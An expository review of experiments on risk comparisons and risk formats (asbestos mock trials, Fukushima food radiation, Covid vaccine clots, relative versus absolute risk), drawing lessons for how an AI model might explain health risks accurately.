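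Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's Department of Environmental Protection, took up the first objection in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict* (Johnson, 2003). Johnson gave more than 200 New Jersey residents the same statements and seven measures. The study kept the original, calm scenario and added a hostile one, in which the participant's own town was in conflict over the plant's safety and the manager was a stranger. The calm scenario reproduced the 1990 result, and the ratings in the hostile scenario were no closer to the ranking. The ranking also didn't fit the ratings of people who might have been expected to share the manual's view of audiences, such as those who lived near industry, often worried about pollution or said the scenario made them angry.

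*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) reports an experiment with 303 residents, prompted by the second objection. Johnson cut the set to ten comparisons and removed text that did not compare anything, such as promises to reduce emissions. Some participants saw an extra sentence after each comparison: "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." The manual warns managers against implying exactly this, but adding the claim did not lower the ratings. All ten comparisons had positive average ratings on every measure, with or without the claim and with or without conflict.

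Two other results of the 2004 experiment matter more for an assistant. Participants who had not seen the acceptability claim were as likely as the others to think the comparison was meant to persuade them to accept the risk. So leaving out the verdict did not stop readers from inferring one, at least when the speaker was a factory manager. The comparisons also raised people's estimates of the factory's benefits, even though they contained no information about benefits, and did not significantly lower estimates of its risk. One theory is that people judge risks and benefits partly by a general feeling of like or dislike, so good news about one improves their view of the other.

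The only sign that the claim did harm was that people who read it in the hostile scenario found the factory's risk less acceptable than people in the calm scenario did. But the two scenarios differed in the level of conflict as well as in the claim, so the conflict alone may explain the result.

### What people asked for when they could talk

Focus groups gave very different results. *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons* (Johnson, 2003) summarises two of them, with 22 people in all. Participants objected, without prompting, to comparisons of industrial risks with smoking or driving. They wanted to compare like with like, such as tap water with bottled water, or one way of generating electricity with another.

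They also reacted differently depending on who was making the decision. Comparisons about what a company or government planned to do made them uneasy or even hostile, because they felt they had no control over the outcome. They welcomed comparisons that would help with their own choices at home, such as what to do about radon or drinking water, and wanted the government to provide more of these.

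Johnson then gave customers of two water companies a comparison they said they wanted, between their tap water and bottled water. The safety records of the tap and bottled water were similar. One of the 200 bottled waters on sale in New Jersey had broken a health standard, and the customers' tap water had broken none. The comparison did not improve customers' opinion of their tap water, reduce their concern about its safety or change their plans to buy bottled water. A comparison with other companies' tap water did improve their opinion of their own, but it did not change their concern or their plans.

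Comparing a pollutant's level with an official standard is a first-rank type of comparison, but even it gave mixed results in Johnson's later work. It worked fairly well for the private well owners in *Public Views on Drinking Water Standards as Risk Indicators* (Johnson, 2008). Most of them valued the comparison, trusted the standard and could tell how their own water measured up. Most who remembered an unsatisfactory result installed a treatment system. In a study by Johnson and Caron Chess of people who lived near factories, about half doubted that the government would set pollution limits properly. In the study's hypothetical cases, a chemical just under the standard in a source of drinking water caused as much concern as one just over it. The well owners had a decision to make and the means to act on it, which may explain part of the difference.

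### What the ratings can show

The surveys are good evidence against the ranking as a general prediction. The ranking failed in all of them, in calm and hostile scenarios and among New Jersey residents as well as the original four groups. Participants' preferences also varied so much that no single order would have suited most of them.

The surveys are weaker evidence about the types of comparison themselves. The first two used one example of each type, so a rating could reflect the wording as much as the type. Several first-rank examples in the manual include promises of further improvement, and one offers the manager's home phone number. Johnson found that people responded particularly well to promises to keep reducing the risk, although these are not comparisons. The surveys also tested few statements. The correlations were based on average scores, and with 14 statements a correlation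 has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Any one of the surveys could therefore have missed a weak relationship with the ranking, but probably not a strong one.

Positive ratings are also easy to get. Someone who imagines helping a friend prepare a talk has no child living next to the plant, and may give credit for effort to any statement that tries to explain something. Most of these experiments used volunteers, many from parent-teacher associations and Scout groups, who may be more obliging than residents at an angry public meeting. The focus groups, by contrast, may have overstated objections. They included only 22 people, and in a discussion one person's complaint about unlike comparisons can spread to the others. Johnson suggests another possible explanation, based on evidence described as scanty and anecdotal, that people may tolerate such comparisons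 more in writing than in person. If so, the survey results are the better guide to a chatbot's written answers.

The most serious limit here is that the scales measured how participants felt about a statement, not whether they understood the risk. A participant can find a statement clear without being able to say afterwards how large the risk is, and can find it reassuring because it has misled them. A dose comparison that makes a scan sound harmless might score very well on clarity, trust and reassurance. Asking people to judge the risk itself, as Slovic and colleagues did in a mock trial about asbestos in a school, comes closer to testing whether a comparison misleads them.

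### From a plant manager to an assistant

Much of the manual's advice deals with distrust of the company. It tells managers to admit the company's stake, not to expect trust, and to point to outside checks such as government inspections. An assistant mostly doesn't face that distrust. Someone who asks an assistant about a scan has chosen the source and usually has their own decision to make, much like the household choices the focus groups wanted comparisons for.

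That does not make comparing unlike risks any safer. A patient who trusts an assistant may not look for flaws in its numbers the way residents who distrust a company will. According to Johnson's summary, explicitly claiming that the risk was acceptable increased trust in the speaker. If the same happens with assistants, a patient could trust an answer more because it ends by telling them not to worry, which the numbers don't support. These surveys can't show whether it does, because the speaker was always a plant manager.

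Some of the comparisons in the second rank also work well for an assistant. For a patient, it is often useful to compare having a scan with not having it, or to compare two tests that would answer the same question. The manual also warns against leaving out alternatives with a lower risk than the one under discussion, and this warning applies directly to assistants.

Other parts of the ranking make little sense for a patient. A statement that a hospital's scanners deliver 40% less radiation than last year's is in the first rank, but it doesn't help a patient decide whether to have a scan today. The third rank includes one of the most informative comparisons available, between the risk from one source and the risk of the same harm from all sources. For example, the FDA compares 401 fatal cancers among 2,000 scanned patients with 400 without the scan.

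Sandman's later checklist, *Is This a Good Risk Comparison* (Sandman, 1993), is short and easier to adapt than the ranking because it covers the speaker's purpose and the listener's needs. Sandman asks whether the data on both risks are sound, whether the speaker would find the comparison useful or irritating if the risk were their own concern, and whether the comparison is meant to pre-empt the decision about acceptability. To test the speaker's motives, he also suggests checking whether they have included any risk smaller than the one under discussion. An assistant answering the question about the anaesthetic could include a smaller risk, such as a day of ordinary life, and a larger one, such as complications of the surgery itself.

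## Experiments that compare one hazard with another

The surveys that tested the 1988 ranking asked people what they thought of a comparison. A second group of experiments showed people a comparison and then asked about the risk itself, which is closer to what happens when a patient reads an assistant's answer. Most measured worry or willingness, and only one, about radiation in Japanese food, scored answers as right or wrong.

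### Asbestos in a school

Slovic and colleagues ran a small experiment for their 1990 reply to the first survey. They recruited 117 people through a community newspaper to act as jurors in a mock trial. A company that had supplied asbestos insulation was accused of exposing a school's students and staff to an unreasonable risk of disease. All the jurors learned that the air contained an average of 0.001 asbestos fibres per cubic centimetre, and that three years at the school raised a student's lifetime risk of death by 0.23 in a million, or about 1 in 4.3 million.

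One group received nothing more. A second group also saw a table of other hazards, such as smoking and peanut butter, and testimony from the company's expert, who said they would have had no concern about sending family members to the school. A third group saw the same material, then a critique by the school's expert. The jurors rated the risk from 1 ("very low") to 7 ("very high") and gave a verdict.

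| What jurors saw | Jurors | Mean risk rating | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure, the table and testimony | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the table, testimony and a critique | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The table and testimony lowered the mean rating by about a point and the share of guilty verdicts by almost half, and the critique cancelled both effects.

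After giving their verdicts, the jurors in the first group saw the table too. Their mean rating fell from 3.53 to 2.13. Of the 30 jurors, 21 lowered their rating and nobody raised it, but only two switched from guilty to not guilty. Most of those who had convicted the company still did so when the risk looked smaller, which fits the argument that a risk's size alone does not determine whether it is acceptable.

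The critique is harder to interpret. The school's expert mainly argued that the risk was unacceptable, because children had no choice about attending and the asbestos gave them no benefit that a safer material could not. The expert also objected that an average can hide higher peaks, for example during repairs, but conceded that the risk might be very low. Yet the jurors who read this critique rated the risk exactly as high as those who had seen no table. Their ratings may have partly reflected whether they thought anyone should have exposed children to the risk, and not only how high they thought it was. If so, the lower ratings in the second group may not show a better grasp of the number either.

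The groups were small, and Slovic and colleagues called the trial artificial and urged caution. No whole number of jurors out of 30 makes 54%, so some of the first group probably gave no verdict.

### Three years compared with a lifetime

The hazard table compared three years at the school with exposures that mostly last a lifetime, a fault that neither expert mentioned. The last column below divides each risk by the length of the exposure, taking a lifetime as 70 years.

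| Hazard | Deaths per million, as jurors saw them | Length of exposure | Deaths per million per year of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking a pack a day | 88,000 | 20 years | 4,400 |
| A diet drink with saccharin every day | 170 | Lifetime | 2.4 |
| Chest X-rays | 41 | Not stated | Unknown |
| Four tablespoons of peanut butter a day | 11 | Presumably lifetime | 0.16 |
| Living in a brick house | 4 | Presumably lifetime | 0.06 |
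| Attending the school | 0.23 | 3 years | 0.08 |

In the jurors' version, the brick house looks 17 times as dangerous as the school, but the school is about a third more dangerous when both risks are measured per year. On that yearly basis, the risk from peanut butter falls from 48 times the school's to about twice.

Both columns are correct. Students leave after three years, so the total correctly measures what the school adds to one child's lifetime risk. But the company was also accused of endangering the staff. If risk rises in proportion to time, a teacher who stays for 30 years faces about 2.3 deaths per million, which is more than half the lifetime figure for the brick house. An assistant that copied the table into an answer to that teacher would understate the risk by a factor of ten.

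The table also fails one of Sandman's checks, because it contains no risk smaller than the school's. Every row makes the asbestos look trivial.

### Dismissing the criticism in advance

Johnson repeated the mock trial in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002). The table again lowered the ratings and the critique again raised them, but both shifts were smaller than in 1990. The new jurors were older (mean age 52), while the original sample came from a college town. They also started with lower ratings of risk and guilt, which left less room for the table to reduce them.

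Johnson also added what psychologists call an inoculation, in which the company's expert raised the likely criticisms first and argued that they were wrong, irrelevant or unavoidable. When the school's expert then made those criticisms, they had less effect than without the inoculation, or none.

The inoculation worked even against the criticisms that were sound. This should worry anyone who designs an assistant to sound balanced, because an answer that begins "of course these risks are different, but" could protect a bad comparison from a reader's doubts in the same way. Naming a real limitation helps the reader only if the rest of the answer accounts for it. Johnson advised officials to refute criticisms in advance only "where appropriate and accurate".

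Jurors' existing beliefs mattered more than the comparison or the critique, as did their age, sex, education and income. Examples of these beliefs were that contact with a carcinogen eventually leads to cancer, or that imposing small risks on people is acceptable. One short comparison probably can't change such beliefs much.

*Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004), a follow-up with the same trial, varied individual parts of the comparison. People were more concerned when the comparison covered injuries and illnesses as well as deaths. Showing deaths as a yearly count or as a chance per million made no difference. A narrative that explained and justified the comparison lowered ratings of both risk and guilt, so the expert's testimony in 1990 may have caused some of the effect that seemed to come from the table. Asking people to decide as parents instead of jurors did not make them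 more concerned.

### Radiation in Japanese food

Murakami, Nakatani and Oki (2016) ran the experiment that did test understanding, reported in *Evaluation of Risk Perception and Risk-Comparison Information Regarding Dietary Radionuclides*. In December 2015, almost five years after the Fukushima nuclear accident, they surveyed 9,249 people online in Fukushima, Tokyo and Osaka about radioactive caesium in their food. Each person saw one of 15 versions of the information.

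All 15 versions gave the yearly radiation dose from caesium in the local diet. Nine, including the researchers' baseline version, gave no other figure for the risk from that radiation. Four added the resulting chance of dying from cancer, and two added the average loss of life expectancy. Most versions also included a comparison, for example with the legal limit for food, natural radiation, a flight to New York, arsenic in rice and seaweed, or smoking.

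The cancer figure for Fukushima is the yearly dose, 0.0016 mSv (0.0000016 sieverts), multiplied by the researchers' assumed 4% risk of fatal cancer per sievert. This gives a risk of 0.000000064 from a year of eating local food, which is 0.0064 deaths per 100,000 people, or about 1 in 16 million. The FDA's estimate for CT scans implies 5% per sievert, which would give about 1 in 12.5 million. For Tokyo, where the dose was 0.0010 mSv, the researchers estimated 0.0040 deaths per 100,000 and a loss of life expectancy of 17 seconds.

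The participants then reported whether they intuitively understood the level of risk, which measures felt understanding. They also compared the chance of dying from a year's caesium with the yearly chance of dying in a traffic accident, choosing from five options that ran from "higher" down to "about 1/1000", which was the correct answer. Finally, they reported how large the risk seemed, how accurate the information seemed, and whether they could accept the risk.

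The results are odds ratios, with the dose alone as the baseline. For example, if 30% of the people who saw only the dose answered the traffic question correctly, an odds ratio of 1.55 would mean that about 40% of those who saw the better version answered it correctly. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the dose alone.

| Information added to the dose | Felt understanding | Tested understanding | Risk seems large |
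|---|---|---|---|
| No clear health effects seen below 100 mSv | 2.94* | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Doses in other prefectures | 2.02* | 0.81 | 1.38* |
| Smoking risk | 3.08* | 1.08 | 1.06 |
| Cancer risk from the radiation | 2.25* | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Cancer risk from the radiation, and arsenic risk | 2.56* | 1.14 | 1.46* |
| Cancer risk from the radiation, and smoking risk | 2.81* | 1.55* | 0.90 |
| Loss of life expectancy, and smoking risk | 2.40* | 0.82 | 1.21 |

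All 14 versions with extra information made people more likely to feel that they understood. Only one, which gave both the cancer risk from the radiation and the smoking risk, made them more likely to choose the right answer. The version that gave the smoking risk without the cancer risk made people feel most strongly that they understood, but it hardly improved their answers on the test.

The statement about 100 mSv told people that studies had found no clear health effects below that dose. It strongly increased people's sense that they understood and slightly increased acceptance, but it did not improve their test results. Among people who saw radiation as a poorly understood danger, it lowered the odds of a correct answer by 28%.

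Two versions made the risk seem larger, one that listed the doses in other prefectures and one that compared the cancer risk with the risk from arsenic. Murakami and colleagues concluded that comparisons other than the successful one can lead people to overestimate the risk. This slightly overstates the findings for most versions, because their test results were no different from those for the dose alone. Those versions failed to correct an overestimate, and only the two described above seem to have added to it.

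The successful version compared a risk from food with the risk from smoking, the kind of unrelated risk that the 1988 ranking put last. Yet it did not make people trust the information less, and smokers reacted to the smoking comparisons much as non-smokers did. It also had no clear effect on whether people accepted the food risk. This is close to the ideal result for an assistant, because people learned how small the risk was without being pushed to accept or reject it.

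The evidence for the successful version is limited. Only about 300 people saw it, all of them in Tokyo. Because 14 versions were each compared with the dose alone, one could have done better by luck, but this is unlikely. The confidence interval, from 1.18 to 2.03, implies a p-value of about 0.0015, and the chance of at least one result that strong among 14 useless versions is about 2%. However, the intervals for several other versions overlap with this one.

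A more important weakness here is that the test could detect only overestimates of the risk, because the correct answer was the lowest option. Someone who thought the risk was a millionth of the traffic risk would have chosen the same answer as someone who knew it was a thousandth. Anything that made the risk seem tiny would therefore improve the score.

Even the smoking figure looks doubtful. The English text of the study equates the cancer risk from smoking with a dose of 1,000 to 2,000 mSv a year. At 4% per sievert, each year of smoking would add a 4% to 8% chance of fatal cancer, and the total would reach 100% within 25 years. The asbestos table gave 88,000 deaths per million, or 8.8%, for 20 years of smoking a pack a day. The Japanese figure is much more plausible as the total for a smoking habit than as a yearly dose. The words "per year" may be a mistake in the paper or its translation.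 But if participants saw them too, the most successful comparison in the experiment exaggerated the risk of smoking many times over, and the test results could not have shown this.

### Vaccine clots and road deaths

In early 2021, reports of rare blood clots after AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine led many people to compare the risk with others, and several researchers tested such comparisons. In the largest trial, reported in *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* (Sudharsanan, Favaretti and colleagues, 2022), 8,998 adults in the United States and Britain read about a hypothetical vaccine that might cause serious blood clots in 1 out of 100,000 people. A third saw no comparison, a third saw the death rate from motor accidents, and a third saw the death rate from Covid-19. Half of each group also saw the words "very low risk" after the number.

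Without a comparison, 65% of participants were willing to take the vaccine. The comparison with road deaths raised willingness by 2.4 percentage points, with a confidence interval that only just excluded zero. The Covid-19 comparison raised it by 0.8 points, which could easily be due to chance. The two intervals overlap heavily, so the trial does not show that the road comparison works better. The label "very low risk" raised willingness by 3.0 points, although it added no information about how likely the clots were. The label and the road comparison together raised it by 6.1 points.

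The trial's protocol, *The effect of framing and communicating COVID-19 vaccine side-effect risks* (2021), gives the exact wording of the comparison. The two risks are poorly matched, because clots are counted per vaccinated person and road deaths per head of population per year, and because a clot is not always fatal. American participants read that 12 in 100,000 people had died on the roads, and British participants read 2.6 in 100,000. The British version that gave a ratio put the clot risk at "almost 1/4th" of the road risk. But 1 divided by 2.6 is 0.38, so the correct ratio was closer to two fifths.

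Sudharsanan and colleagues found no sign that the comparison's effect differed between America, where the road risk was 12 times the clot risk, and Britain, where it was less than three times, though they could not rule out a small difference. If people had reasoned from the numbers, the effect should have been larger in America. The researchers had also expected the Covid-19 comparison to have more effect, since the American death rate it used was 170 in 100,000. People may have responded to the general message that other things are more dangerous and paid little attention to how much more.

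The Covid-19 comparison is at least relevant to the decision, because the vaccine reduces the risk of dying of Covid-19. But the figure was an average for all ages, and more than two thirds of the American participants were 30 or younger. Their risk was far lower than that average, so a correct comparison for them would have been less reassuring.

### Vaccine clots and intensive care

In The BMJ's *Putting risks into context* (2021), Alexandra Freeman, then head of a risk communication centre at Cambridge, argued that communicators should compare events that feel equally bad and let the probabilities differ. Communicators usually compare events that are equally likely, such as a clot and a lottery win. The best comparison is between one person's risk of an outcome with and without a treatment. The next best is between two people's risks of the same outcome, followed by a comparison of two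 outcomes of similar severity.

For the vaccine, Freeman's centre chose the third option. Its graphic compared the clots with the intensive-care admissions that the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks in each age group. The BMJ article acknowledged that nobody had yet tested whether this helped people more than comparisons with unrelated dangers.

*Infographics on risks associated with COVID-19* (Felgendreff, Siegers and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments with the graphic in Germany. In the first, held in April 2021 with 824 people, those who saw the graphic rated the vaccine's risk at 3.63 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.18 among those who did not see it. Seeing the graphic did not change people's intention to have the vaccine.

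The second experiment, with 986 unvaccinated people, again found that the graphic lowered the perceived risk of the vaccine. This time the researchers also asked how likely a blood clot was. The answers were practically the same with the graphic (3.81) as without it (3.87). Both are close to the middle of a scale from "extremely unlikely" to "extremely likely", although only about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people get a blood clot.

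People who saw the graphic therefore worried less about the vaccine without learning how rare the clots were. Felgendreff and colleagues suggest that the benefits shown in the graphic improved people's overall view of the vaccine. That is a reasonable response to learning about benefits, and it may lead to a better decision. But a patient who wanted to know how likely a clot was would not have learned this from the graphic.

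The experiments also varied the infection rate assumed in the graphic, using either 2 or 20 infections per 10,000 people a day. At the higher rate, the vaccine prevents far more intensive-care admissions, while the number of clots stays the same. Ratings and intentions were almost identical at the two rates. This is further evidence that the size of the numbers made little difference, although the participants were Germans reading British figures about a vaccine that many of them already distrusted.

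### Vaccination and infection

Byerley, Horne and colleagues (2024), in *An effective COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy intervention focused on the relative risks*, tested a web tool that used bar charts to compare the risks of vaccination and infection with those of driving, pregnancy, sport and other activities. For example, an unvaccinated 66-year-old with Covid-19 was about as likely to die as a mountaineer who climbs above base camp on Everest (1.6%).

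Before seeing the tool, many of the American participants greatly overestimated both risks and didn't realize how many times larger the risk from infection was. In the first survey, in May 2022, half of them put the chance of a serious reaction to the vaccine at 20% or more, and the median estimate of an unvaccinated person's chance of going to hospital if infected was 26%. For a 40-year-old, the researchers put the chance of hospital admission at 1.42% and the chance of a severe allergic reaction to the Pfizer vaccine at 0.00021%.

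The tool changed which risk people thought was larger. In May, the share who considered infection riskier for themselves than vaccination rose from 48.8% to 62.0%. In November, with 615 new participants, it rose from 54.5% to 61.6%. Half of the 400 participants in May saw a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention instead of the tool, and this belief did not change significantly among them. But the researchers tested each group's change separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct comparison between the groups.

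Putting two risks in the right order is a modest gain in accuracy, though a more useful one than feeling calm. One of the exercises in the survey asked people to use the tool to compare hospital admission with an allergic reaction, so the question afterwards was partly a memory test. The researchers did not ask for the percentage estimates again, so someone who still believed that 20% of vaccinated people have a serious reaction could have answered correctly by believing that infection was worse.

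Users could easily miss that the tool gave the risk from Covid-19 only for people who catch it, whereas everyone who has the vaccine faces the vaccine's risks. A person deciding about a vaccine would also need to know how likely they were to catch the disease.

### The contraceptive pill

Perhaps the best-known comparison of the time was between the risk of clots from the vaccine and from the contraceptive pill. There seems to be no published trial of its effect on readers, but a public example shows one way it can go wrong. According to the New Statesman, the British vaccine adviser Anthony Harnden tried to calm television viewers by comparing the vaccine's clot risk, about 1 in 250,000, with the pill's, between 5 and 12 in 10,000. Many women responded with alarm and anger about the pill, and some complained that nobody had warned them of the risk.

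Many people were comfortable with the reference risk because they did not know how large it was. The comparison relied on the mistaken assumption that their comfort came from knowing its size. An assistant could make the same mistake with any familiar medicine, and the person most affected might be someone who takes it every day.

The figures were also a poor match. Science Feedback's *Oral contraceptives are a bigger risk factor for blood clot formation* points out that vaccinated people include men and women of many ages, while pill users are women within a narrower age range. Most clots linked to the pill are also less dangerous than the ones that alarmed vaccine regulators, which often form in the veins that drain the brain. An expert in Romper's *Stop making bad tweets about birth control blood clot risks* put the risk of that kind of clot at about 16 per million pill users. The vaccine's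 1 in 250,000 equals 4 per million. By these figures, the pill is about four times as risky for that kind of clot, and the ratio of 125 or more in the original comparison comes mostly from counting milder clots.

Comparing the vaccine with Covid-19 is a better match, because both can cause clots. The University of Oxford's *Covid-19, not vaccination, presents biggest blood clot risks* (2021) announced a study that found much higher risks after infection than after vaccination. Such comparisons still need care. The review *COVID-19 Vaccines and Thrombosis* compares a 16.5% rate of lung clots among Covid-19 patients with 11 extra clots per 100,000 vaccinations, a ratio of 1,500. But the patients were presumably ill enough to need hospital care, and their figure includes all lung clots, while the vaccine figure includes only those above the usual number.

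### Why less worry is not better understanding

Most of these comparisons changed how people felt about a risk. The asbestos table, the road deaths and the intensive-care graphic made people less concerned or more willing. Only two comparisons showed evidence of improving accuracy. The vaccination tool helped some people see which of two risks was larger, and the Japanese version with both cancer and smoking risks helped some people judge roughly how small a risk was.

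Lower worry doesn't show that people understood a risk, even when the risk really is small, as it was in all these experiments. People who overestimate a small risk should worry less once they understand it, but they will also worry less if someone they trust tells them to relax, or if a table lists only larger dangers. The label "very low risk" raised willingness as much as the road comparison did, even though it contained no new number.

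When people underestimate a risk, such as cancer from alcohol, understanding it better should make them worry more. A fair trial would therefore use the same kind of comparison for a small risk and a large one, and check whether people's estimates moved towards the truth in both cases. None of these experiments did that. Where the numbers did vary, as with the two infection rates in Germany or the British and American road deaths, people's reactions hardly changed.

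Until such a trial exists, the Japanese results are the best guide for an assistant. People who saw the radiation dose compared with smoking felt informed but did no better on the test. They did better when the text also gave the chance of dying from the radiation, which suggests that a comparison works best alongside the absolute risk, not in place of it.

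## Experiments on how a single risk is expressed

An answer can mislead people about a risk even when it mentions no other hazard, for example by comparing the risk with what it would be without a treatment, with other people's risk, or with the top of a scale. Even a plain figure such as 1 in 3,000 can seem larger or smaller depending on how the assistant writes it.

Researchers have tested ways of expressing a single risk far more often than comparisons between hazards. An American project, Making Numbers Meaningful, reviewed 316 articles on communicating health probabilities, published up to 2020, and graded the evidence for each effect. A grade of "strong" means credible findings mostly agree, not that the effect is large. Many of the findings concern how big or worrying a risk seemed to people, not whether they judged it correctly.

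### A 50% lower risk

In March 2019 the BBC News website ran a story about a study that linked eating mushrooms with a lower chance of mild cognitive impairment, a loss of memory or thinking ability that falls short of dementia. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, worked with the BBC to show each reader one of two versions. Some readers were told that eating more than two portions of mushrooms a week lowered the chances of impairment by 50%, compared with eating less than one. Others were given the absolute risks: about 9 in 100 people who ate the larger amount had a diagnosis, compared with 19 in 100 who ate the smaller amount. The analysis covers 1,093 readers who completed a survey linked at the end of the story.

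Of the readers who had seen only the 50%, 189 guessed the two absolute risks, and 97% of them were wrong. The mean error was 16.1 percentage points for the higher risk and 9.4 for the lower, and 30 of the 189 put the risk higher for people who ate more mushrooms. The median guesses, 17 and 9 in 100, were very close to the truth because high and low guesses cancelled out. An assistant answers one person at a time, so an accurate median across many readers is little help.

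Another 313 readers, who had seen the absolute risks and only had to recall them, had mean errors of 5.6 and 3.5 points. The gap between the groups shows how much less accurate readers are when a story leaves out the absolute risks. It doesn't show that the 50% misled anyone, because one group was estimating and the other was remembering. Testing whether the 50% itself helped or hurt would have required a third group who guessed after reading a story with no numbers.

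Readers found the two versions equally interesting and, in most conditions, equally easy to understand. But people who read the relative version and had to guess the absolute risks before rating it rated it less clear, presumably because guessing made them notice what they didn't know. People who read an assistant's answer are rarely asked to make such a guess, so they may never notice that they don't know the absolute risks.

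The survey also asked some readers of the absolute version for the relative reduction. The correct answer was 53%, but the most common one was 10%, the difference in percentage points. Farmer and colleagues admit that their question was ambiguous, and an assistant's answer can be ambiguous in the same way. "The risk is 10% lower" could mean a fall from 19 in 100 to either 9 in 100 or about 17 in 100.

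The participants had a mean age of 52, four in five had a degree, and all had reached the end of the story, so other readers might make larger errors. Both versions also said that mushrooms "lowered" the chances of impairment, a fault that absolute numbers can't fix. The underlying study was cross-sectional, measuring diet and impairment at the same time, so it can't rule out that people with impairment had changed what they ate.

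Relative figures also affect decisions. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 57% of patients would choose a medicine when its benefit was given in relative terms, but only 15% when it was given in absolute terms. In another, 94% of doctors shown the relative reduction in deaths judged a drug effective, compared with 68% of those shown the same result as a drop of 2 percentage points. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), one of the Making Numbers Meaningful reviews, reports the same pattern in 14 of 17 findings and rates the evidence strong.

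Giving the baseline risk along with the percentage change is not enough. In the study of patients choosing a medicine, only 28% could identify the absolute benefit from those two figures. It is safer to write out both absolute risks, but the wording still matters. Benda and colleagues report moderate evidence that people worry less about a side effect when they read "3 more people in 100, on top of 10 in 100" than when they read "13 in 100 instead of 10 in 100". *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013), a guide for people who write decision aids for patients, recommends giving the absolute risks and, if possible, the difference between them.

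### The 1995 warning about the contraceptive pill

In 1995, letters to British doctors and media reports warned that the newer "third-generation" contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. *Words or numbers?* (Büchter, Fechtelpeter and colleagues, 2014) puts the absolute increase at 0.014%, or about 1 in 7,000. The risk therefore doubled, from about 1 in 7,000 to about 2 in 7,000.

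Readers of the mushroom story could make a sensible guess at the baseline because cognitive impairment is fairly common. Farmer and colleagues doubt that even the median guess would be right for a disease with a baseline of 1 in 10,000. A woman who read in 1995 that her pill doubled the risk of clots probably had no idea what the risk was without it.

According to Büchter and colleagues, many women stopped taking the pill because of the warning, which led to large numbers of unwanted pregnancies and abortions, but they give no figures. Blaming the relative format requires showing both that pregnancies rose after the warning and that women would have stayed on the pill if they had read "1 more in 7,000", a version nobody received. The letters, headlines and doctors' advice all came at about the same time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the number from the general alarm. Some women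 may also have had good reason to change pills. If an older pill works as well and carries half the risk, a person can sensibly prefer it even when both risks are tiny.

The absolute increase in risk changes with the baseline. The British adviser who compared Covid-19 vaccine clots with the pill in 2021 put the pill's risk at between 5 and 12 in 10,000, whereas the newer pills' risk was about 3 in 10,000 based on the 1995 figures. If the baseline were 5 in 10,000, doubling it would add 5 clots per 10,000 women, more than three times the increase in the 1995 figures. An assistant that uses the 1995 story to show how small the pill's risk is could therefore understate that risk.

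### Above or below average

People who learn their risk often want to know whether it is high for someone like them. *Adherence of Internet-Based Cancer Risk Assessment Tools to Best Practices*, a content analysis of online cancer calculators, gives the example of a woman with a 5% chance of breast cancer over five years, which may mean little to her until she learns that it is above average. But the paper also warns, citing work by Angela Fagerlin and colleagues, that people who learn only that their risk is below average may be less motivated to prevent the disease.

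In 2007, Fagerlin, Zikmund-Fisher and Ubel tested information about how a person's risk compares with the average. Benda and colleagues report that people rated a drug's effectiveness as more important when they believed their risk was above average than when they believed it was below, although the risk was the same. In a different experiment, a second line showing the average person's risk did not change how effective exercise seemed. Benda and colleagues therefore rate the evidence on this effect as inconsistent.

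The average risk is mostly a distraction when someone is deciding about treatment. Suppose a pill lowers someone's risk from 10% to 5%. It prevents 5 cases among 100 such people whether the average risk is 3% or 20%. Truthfully telling someone that their risk is below average can still discourage them from taking a worthwhile treatment. The average is more useful to someone who wants to know whether anything about them, such as a family history, has raised their risk.

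Showing several other people's risks avoids some of this trouble, because how high the reader's risk looks then doesn't depend on a single comparison. In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, Freeman, Kerr and colleagues (2021) studied how to tell people their chance of dying if they caught the disease. They interviewed members of the public and doctors, and surveyed 5,520 British adults in June and July 2020. They recommend showing the reader's risk beside those of several "personas", imaginary people of different ages and health whose risks range from very low to very high. Participants found it less helpful to see the likelihood of other dangers they faced.

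The personas make a well-matched comparison because they all have the same disease and the risk being compared is always death. A healthy 50-year-old's risk looks low next to that of an 80-year-old with heart disease but high next to a child's, so the personas need to include people at both higher and lower risk. Freeman and colleagues also report that the effects in their surveys were generally small. People can find a comparison helpful without understanding the risk any better, as the Japanese experiment on radiation in food showed.

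"Heart age" compares a person's cardiovascular risk with other people's in one number. A 50-year-old with a heart age of 60 has a higher risk than is normal at 50. In *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Ancker, Benda and colleagues (2025) cite a credible experiment in which people remembered their heart age better than their percentage risk after two weeks. The companion review, Ancker and colleagues' *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (2025), found only weak evidence that heart age makes people more concerned. According to the same review, no calculator is universally accepted, so two assistants could give the same person different heart ages. Heart age also doesn't show the absolute risk, which may be small even for someone whose heart is "ten years older" than they are.

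### Position on a scale

A risk ladder is a vertical scale with low risks at the bottom and high ones at the top. Public agencies have used ladders to explain hazards such as radon. In 1994 Sandman, Weinstein and Miller found that people perceived a greater threat when the same risk appeared higher on the ladder.

The designer of a ladder decides where a risk goes by choosing the ends and the spacing. Many ladders use a logarithmic scale, on which each step multiplies the risk by the same amount, because a linear scale would squeeze the small risks together at the bottom. On a logarithmic ladder that runs from 1 in a million to certainty, a risk of 1 in 1,000 sits halfway up. If the ladder stops at 1 in 100, the same risk sits three quarters of the way up. On a linear ladder from zero to 1 in 100, it sits a tenth of the way up.

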